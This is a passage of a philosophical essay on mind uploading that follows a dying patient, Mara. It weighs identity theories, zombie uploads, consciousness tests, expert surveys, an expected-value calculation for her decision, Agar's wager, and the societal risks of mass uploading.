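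Weber concludes that gradual uploading turns one brain into an artificial brain, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy a brain and create another. On the narrow view, people survive only as long as their mental hardware does, so they could survive gradual uploading but not the other two methods. Weber calls this position selective optimism and claims only that it is reasonable, not that it is certain.

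This shows that Wiley and Koene were too quick to infer that two procedures with the same result must be equivalent, since a thing's history often matters to its identity. But the figures in the example depend on how long a part takes to become established, and a chip does its neuron's job as soon as it takes over. Without that delay, replacing parts one by one would still differ from replacing them all at once, but it would be less clear why doing it over a day should be more dangerous than doing it over a year. Selective optimism also implies that there are borderline cases of survival. Weber thinks these seem impossible mainly because we imagine our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience.

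Wiley and Koene would reject the comparison with cars. They point out that people speak of one book although it has many copies, and suggest that a mind is likewise a pattern that different objects can carry at different times. But BioDave would not agree to die just because DigiDave was in good health, even though a reader who loses one copy of a book can replace it with another. Wiley and Koene would say that the two had branched into separate descendants of Dave. That explains why BioDave objects, but it makes a person much less like a book.

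Selective optimism doesn't help Mara, because the company offers only a destructive scan. If Weber is right, she would die even if her upload were conscious and remembered everything. If Wiley and Koene are right, she would lose nothing by accepting the scan instead of waiting for a gradual method.

### A conscious stranger and a zombie with Mara's values

So far, Mara's experience and her values have mostly gone together. Two imagined successors separate them. The first, the stranger, results from a gradual replacement during which Mara's stream of experience never stops, but engineers rewrite her values. The stranger has her memories but is bored by Bach and doesn't care what happens to her brother. The second is a zombie upload made from a scan. It feels nothing but, if values don't need experience, it has all of Mara's values. Both successors have artificial bodies, so neither is the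 living animal that Mara was.

| Theory | Is the stranger Mara? | Is the zombie upload Mara? | Which does the theory prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with any cause | Probably, through memory and belief | Yes, if mental states are defined by what they do | The zombie upload, which has more of the connections |
| Psychological continuity with the same hardware | Probably | No | The stranger |
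| Phenomenal continuity | Yes | No | The stranger |
| Animalism | No | No | Neither |
| Closest continuer | Only if the stream counts for more | Only if values and character count for more | It depends on what counts as close |
| Further fact | Only if the fact goes with it | Only if the fact goes with it | Unknown, but the stranger if souls have the experiences |

The stranger is the better candidate for continuing her under phenomenal continuity because it has her stream of consciousness, and under the hardware theory because her brain became the stranger's step by step. If the engineers had instead made a conscious stranger from a scan, neither it nor the zombie upload would continue her under the hardware theory.

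The answers would also change if the engineers erased Mara's memories. In another of Gottlieb's cases, John murders Bill, and a machine then replaces John's psychology with a gentle and forgiving one without interrupting his stream of consciousness. Gottlieb says that the later John is the same subject of experience but should not be punished, because he is not the same person in the sense that matters for blame. By this standard, Mara would still be the same subject after losing her memories, but she could not be held to her earlier promises. On Gottlieb's view, the zombie upload would be neither the same subject nor the same person, because beings like us can remain the same person only by remaining the same subject.

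We can compare the successors by asking which of them Mara should be afraid for. If she learns tonight that one of them will burn its hand badly tomorrow, the zombie upload would feel no pain, but the stranger would, and the pain would come in the same stream as the experiences she is having now. Bernard Williams, whose puzzle is the starting point for Dainton and Bayne, imagined being told that he would be tortured, but would first lose his memories and character. He thought that this would only give him more to fear. Gottlieb's answer about pain in the afterlife doesn't help here, because the stranger can want the pain to stop. Mara's fear is good evidence that concern for one's own future follows experience more closely than it follows values, although it is evidence about how people think, and they could be mistaken.

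She would choose differently if she had to leave her savings to one of them, because the zombie upload would spend the money on her brother and the stranger would spend it on itself. She could reasonably leave everything to the zombie upload while believing it was not her, just as she might leave it to a reliable cousin.

Of these theories, only the wide psychological view clearly allows the zombie upload to continue Mara, and only if memories and beliefs don't require experience. If she hopes to wake up after the scan, a zombie upload would not fulfil that hope, because it would experience nothing. But it could still be what she wants if her main aim is for her brother to have a carer who knows him as well as she does.

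## Deciding whether to upload when the answer is unknown

Mara has to decide whether to upload before philosophers agree on whether the upload would be conscious or would be her. If she refuses, her illness will certainly kill her. Her decision should depend on what she can find out about the machine, how likely she thinks each outcome is, and how much of her remaining life she would give up for the chance of a longer one.

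### What questioning an upload could show

Even if the company let Mara talk to a thousand uploads of earlier customers, their claims to be conscious would be no evidence either way, because uploads would make those claims whether or not they were conscious. Her brother could live with her upload for ten years and still not know whether it was conscious.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to win people over by making them laugh and cry, and by getting angry with anyone who doubts them. Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, points out that people who think computers cannot be conscious expect the same behaviour. He also doubts that gradually replacing a brain with implants would reveal a loss. He compares this to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names. The patient would probably know about the assistant, but someone whose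 brain was being replaced might not know that the implants were making up for lost powers of thought.

Schneider and Edwin Turner designed their AI Consciousness Test to prevent a machine from simply repeating what people say. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, they propose keeping the machine away from the internet and from information about consciousness and the brain. Examiners would then ask it about ideas that people seem to grasp easily because they are conscious, such as life after death or two minds swapping bodies. At the most elementary level, they would ask whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. It would be most impressive if the machine came up with an idea of this kind unprompted. Schneider and Turner count a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but a failure would show little, because a human infant would fail too.

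Udell and Schwitzgebel note that it would be hard to teach the machine the right amount. One sample question asks whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program, so it must know what survival is, but a clever machine might work out the expected answers from very little information. Their main objection, which they also make to the chip test, is that the test will not persuade the people who want it. Anyone who worries that a machine with the wrong internal structure could talk convincingly about experience without having any can explain a pass that way.

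Mara's upload could not take the test, because it would start with her memories of funerals, ghost stories and arguments about the soul. If technicians deleted everything she had learned about minds, the result would no longer be a functional duplicate of her. They could instead test a different system that had developed in isolation on the same hardware. If that system began to wonder about souls, it could not have copied the idea from people. This would be some evidence that the hardware supports experience, but only for someone who thinks a system without experience would be unlikely to come up with such ideas. Any system built to see and report as people do might come up with them, even without experience.

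### What an inspector would find

Mara could also hire an engineer to examine the machine. What the engineer should look for depends on the theory:

| Theory | What to look for | Likely result on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational invariance | Whether the simulated neurons affect one another as the real ones did | A match, if the copy is detailed enough, so the upload is conscious |
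| Biological naturalism | Metabolism and self-production | Neither, so no experience |
| Block's suggestion about mechanisms | The biological mechanisms that experience may need, which nobody has identified | Different mechanisms, whose importance is unknown |
| Integrated information theory | One large, physically integrated whole | Probably many small ones, so almost no experience |
| Pearce's and Gómez-Emilsson's theories | A unified quantum state or field that takes part in the processing | Nothing suitable, so no unified experience |
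| Illusionism | The functions that Mara's brain performed | A match, if the copy is detailed enough, so the upload lacks nothing she had |

Two philosophers could read a complete engineering report on the machine and still disagree about whether it was conscious. But the report would help Mara choose between machines. If the company had secretly compressed its uploads, none of these theories would give her good reason to expect experience. If the company offered the same emulation on neuromorphic hardware that formed one integrated whole, that machine would satisfy both integrated information theory and organizational invariance. She should prefer it at the same price, even if she thought integrated information theory was probably false.

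### What philosophers and other experts believe

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it, and about 1,000 of those answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. On that question, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 27.5 per cent the view that the person survives. Respondents were less pessimistic about the teletransporter, with 40.1 per cent choosing death and 35.2 per cent survival. Doubts about digital consciousness may explain part of the difference, since the teletransporter produces another living brain. However, more philosophers answered the teletransporter question, so the two groups of respondents were not the same.

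On zombies, 16.4 per cent said they are inconceivable, 36.5 per cent that they are conceivable but impossible, and 24.4 per cent that they are possible. Mara can learn very little from these answers, because the question was about the zombies in the argument against physicalism. A philosopher could call those zombies impossible and still expect her upload to have no experience. On a question about other minds, which is closer to her problem, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

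For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters, and got more optimistic answers. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will create one. The median chance that one will exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants rated brain simulations as the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

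The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

Mara should not use any of these percentages as her own probabilities. Suppose ten philosophers each think it 60 per cent likely that people survive uploading. A survey of which way they lean would show 100 per cent support for survival, although each puts the chance at only 60 per cent. Philosophers have also read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

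Mara could also easily apply a figure to the wrong question. Philosophers who said that uploading is death may have been thinking about identity, consciousness or both. If she took 27.5 per cent as the chance that a conscious upload would be her, and then multiplied it by the chance that it would be conscious, she might count the same doubt twice. The 90 per cent in Caviola and Saad's survey is about whether any computer could have experience, which is a much weaker claim than that the company's computer would. The surveys do show that informed people disagree, so she would be unwise to put the chance of success near zero or one.

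### Mara's choice in numbers

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the parts of her decision fit together. Let *c* be the chance that the upload is conscious and *s* the chance that it is Mara if it is conscious. Let *N* be the length of the upload's life in years, and *B* the number of years she has left in her own body. Let *V* be the value she puts on having something that isn't her, or that feels nothing, carry on her projects. She can measure *V* by asking how much of her own life she would give up to guarantee her brother such a carer. For simplicity, she gives a zombie and a conscious stranger with her values the same *V*.

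She gets the new life only if the upload is both conscious and her, which has a chance of *c* × *s*. Otherwise she gets *V*. So accepting is worth

*c* × *s* × *N* + (1 − *c* × *s*) × *V*,

and refusing is worth *B*. The two are equal when

*c* × *s* = (*B* − *V*) ÷ (*N* − *V*),

which gives the lowest chance of success that would make uploading worthwhile, provided that *V* is less than both *B* and *N*.

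Suppose Mara has one year left and the upload would run for 40. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be conscious and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance that it would be her, so the chance of success is 20 per cent. She would give up half a year of her life to secure her brother a good carer. Accepting is then worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 8.4 years, compared with one year for refusing. She should accept if the chance of success is above 0.5 ÷ 39.5, or about 1.3 per cent, which is far below her estimate. If she would give up her whole remaining year for her brother's sake, she should accept even if she is certain that the upload will be a zombie.

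A healthy person has much more to lose. With *V* set to zero, the break-even chances are:

| | Upload runs for 40 years | Upload runs for 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal patient with 1 year left | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Healthy person with 40 years left | 100% | 20% |

A healthy person who expects another 40 years gains nothing from an upload that lasts equally long, and should refuse unless success is certain. If the upload lasts 200 years, the gamble breaks even at Mara's 20 per cent chance of success. But this assumes that 200 years are five times as good as 40. If they are only three times as good, the healthy person needs a one in three chance to break even.

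The calculation also assumes that the new life would be worth living. A conscious upload could not leave its computer, and a bankrupt or malicious owner might copy it, pause it or make it suffer. If that is likely enough, *N* could be negative, and even a dying patient could end up worse off by uploading. Mara should therefore want to know who would control the machine and whether the upload could switch itself off.

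She may not have to give up her last year. If the company can scan her just as well in her final week as it can today, she can live out nearly all of that year and then take the same gamble. But if she waits, she may die suddenly, or the illness may damage her brain before the scan.

A nondestructive scan would change the decision more for a healthy person than for Mara. If the scan has a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient, it shortens life by an average of 0.4 years for someone with 40 years left, but by only 0.01 years for Mara. The chance that the upload continues the patient may be lower while the original is still alive, and on a closest-continuer theory it is zero. Suppose both patients put the chance of continuation at 20 per cent and the chance that the upload is conscious at 50 per cent. A 40-year upload would then add an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4 years for either of them,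 so the healthy person now has a reason to accept.

But Mara would still be dying after such a scan, and what happened to the copy might not comfort her much. If the upload was conscious, Mara would also have created someone who remembered Mara's whole life and had just learned that her brother still had the original Mara as his sister.

### Uploading as a wager

Agar argues that uploading would be irrational even for people who are fairly confident that computers can be conscious. He sets up the choice like Pascal's wager about belief in God, with Kurzweil on one side and Searle on the other:

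| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |

Pascal promised believers an infinite reward, so any chance that God exists would be enough to justify belief. The rewards in Agar's argument are finite, and he accepts that a tiny chance of Searle being right might not matter. But he thinks a 20 per cent chance, or somewhat less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

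Agar's argument depends on what people would give up by uploading. He expects that before anyone can upload, medicine will reach what Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, when new treatments add years to people's lives faster than those years pass. People deciding whether to upload would then be healthy and might otherwise live for a thousand years. He also thinks they would gain less from uploading than Kurzweil imagines. Most people would not swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Likewise, modest enhancements would satisfy most of the desires people actually have, and someone whose mind was vastly expanded might even stop caring about their children.

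The break-even formula shows how much these assumptions matter. In Agar's example, uploading has an 80 per cent chance of success if the only doubt is about consciousness. Ignoring *V*, it is then worthwhile whenever the new life is worth more than 1.25 times the old one. So a 20 per cent chance of death makes uploading irrational only if the gain is quite small, and people who long for what Kurzweil describes may reasonably disagree with Agar about how large the gain would be.

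In an earlier version of his argument, Agar claimed that any chance of death above zero was enough reason not to upload. Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that so many ordinary actions carry some chance of death that anyone who followed this rule could hardly do anything. He also argued that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he conceded that the size of the risk matters, but argued that it is large because many well-informed people reject the idea that computers can think.

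Agar supported this with another bet. A being who knows everything offers you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true, but you will die if they are false. He is fairly sure that physicalism is true but would not bet his life on it. According to the blog post, this bet only restates the original wager and makes the prize too small. Someone with a week to live might sensibly take the bet if the prize were another 40 years of life.

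Agar himself accepts that uploading could be rational for a person who is dying of cancer and has almost nothing to lose, so his wager is no reason for Mara to refuse. He adds that ways to extend life will probably become available before uploading does, but the blog post points out that this is irrelevant to someone who has to choose in a world where that did not happen.

People can also die by being too cautious. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, imagines a man with a bulging artery deep in his brain. Surgeons offer to cool him to about 10 °C and stop his heart for an hour, which would halt all communication between his neurons. He has read that the self is a pattern of ongoing brain activity, concludes that he could not survive the operation, and refuses. The artery bursts and kills him. Surgeons have actually used this procedure since the late 1950s.

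Hayworth thinks that people who refuse uploading make the same mistake. But the patients who wake up from this surgery still have their own living brains, which everybody agrees can be conscious. Their recovery shows that a person can survive an hour without brain activity, which is evidence against the strictest theories of phenomenal continuity, but it doesn't show that a computer could take over from the brain.

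### Whether a zombie upload would try to regain experience

Some people would upload despite these doubts because they expect a zombie upload to undo the mistake. If Mara learned she had lost her experience, she would want it back, and her upload would have the same dispositions. So if scientists eventually showed that ordinary computers cannot support experience, the upload would ask the company to move it to a suitable machine or back into a living brain. At worst, Mara would then have a gap of some years in her experience.

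The upload would first have to accept a theory that implied it had no experience, despite starting with Mara's certainty that she was conscious. A conscious upload of Mara would find the same theory just as convincing. If the theory was false, the conscious upload would go through a second dangerous transfer for nothing. The argument therefore works only if the upload wants experience and scientists can discover which machines have it, which they may never be able to do.

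Mara could leave instructions so that the plan depends less on the upload's opinion. She might tell the company to move the upload to other hardware if an agreed panel of scientists concludes that its current hardware cannot support experience. But the upload might protest that it was happy and did not want to risk the move. If it had moral status, the company could not simply override its objection, and if the panel was wrong, moving it by force might kill a conscious person.

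There may also be no available system that could give the upload conscious experience. If integrated information theory is correct, engineers might only need to build different circuits. If experience requires living cells, someone would have to grow a brain and wire it to match the upload, including everything the upload had learned since the scan. This could be much harder than uploading.

Even if the return succeeded, Mara's brother might have died in the meantime, and the restored Mara would remember years of concerts that nobody had consciously heard. According to theories that require an unbroken capacity for experience, Mara died during the scan and the restored person would be someone else. If preserving her pattern is enough for survival, she would have survived, and the zombie years would be more like a long time in storage.

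So the possibility that a zombie upload could later become conscious adds some value to uploading, though perhaps not much. Suppose a zombie upload has a 10 per cent chance of one day becoming a conscious Mara with 40 years ahead of her. Since the upload had a 50 per cent chance of being a zombie, this adds about 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 years to the value of accepting.

Mara could get most of the same benefit by having the company store her scan until scientists know more. Hayworth similarly suggests that surgeons embed a brain in plastic so that it can sit on a shelf for a century. But a stored scan cannot cook for her brother, so she might ask the company to start an upload now and also keep the original scan.

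### When everyone uploads

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Uploading could produce such a society without anyone intending it. People would see that their friends seemed the same after uploading, and one by one they would upload too. Bostrom also worries that digital workers without experience might replace those that had it, if they did the same work more cheaply.

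Hayworth predicts that by 2110 uploading will be about as common as laser eye surgery and nobody will seriously ask whether an upload is the same person. The participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected society to still be divided about digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. If Hayworth is right, the end of the debate will still not show that uploads are conscious, because zombie uploads would stop asking the question just as easily.

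The danger for a society differs from the danger for one patient because everybody may share the same risk. Suppose a million people upload and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing all experience. If the risks were independent, like accidents in surgery, about 200,000 people would lose it. But if the doubt is about whether that kind of computer can support experience, there is a 20 per cent chance that everybody loses it and an 80 per cent chance that nobody does. The average loss is the same, but if everybody loses experience, there may be no conscious person left to discover the mistake or benefit from a correction.

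Philosophers who think that a zombie's life can go well would not call such a society worthless, and someone who cared only about preventing suffering might welcome it. Anyone else has a reason to want some people to remain biological and uploads to run on several kinds of machine, so that not everyone would lose conscious experience if one theory turned out to be false. Mara's decision hardly adds to this danger. With a year left to live, she can reasonably accept a 20 per cent chance of waking up, but it would be reckless for a government to urge millions of healthy people to upload at the same odds.
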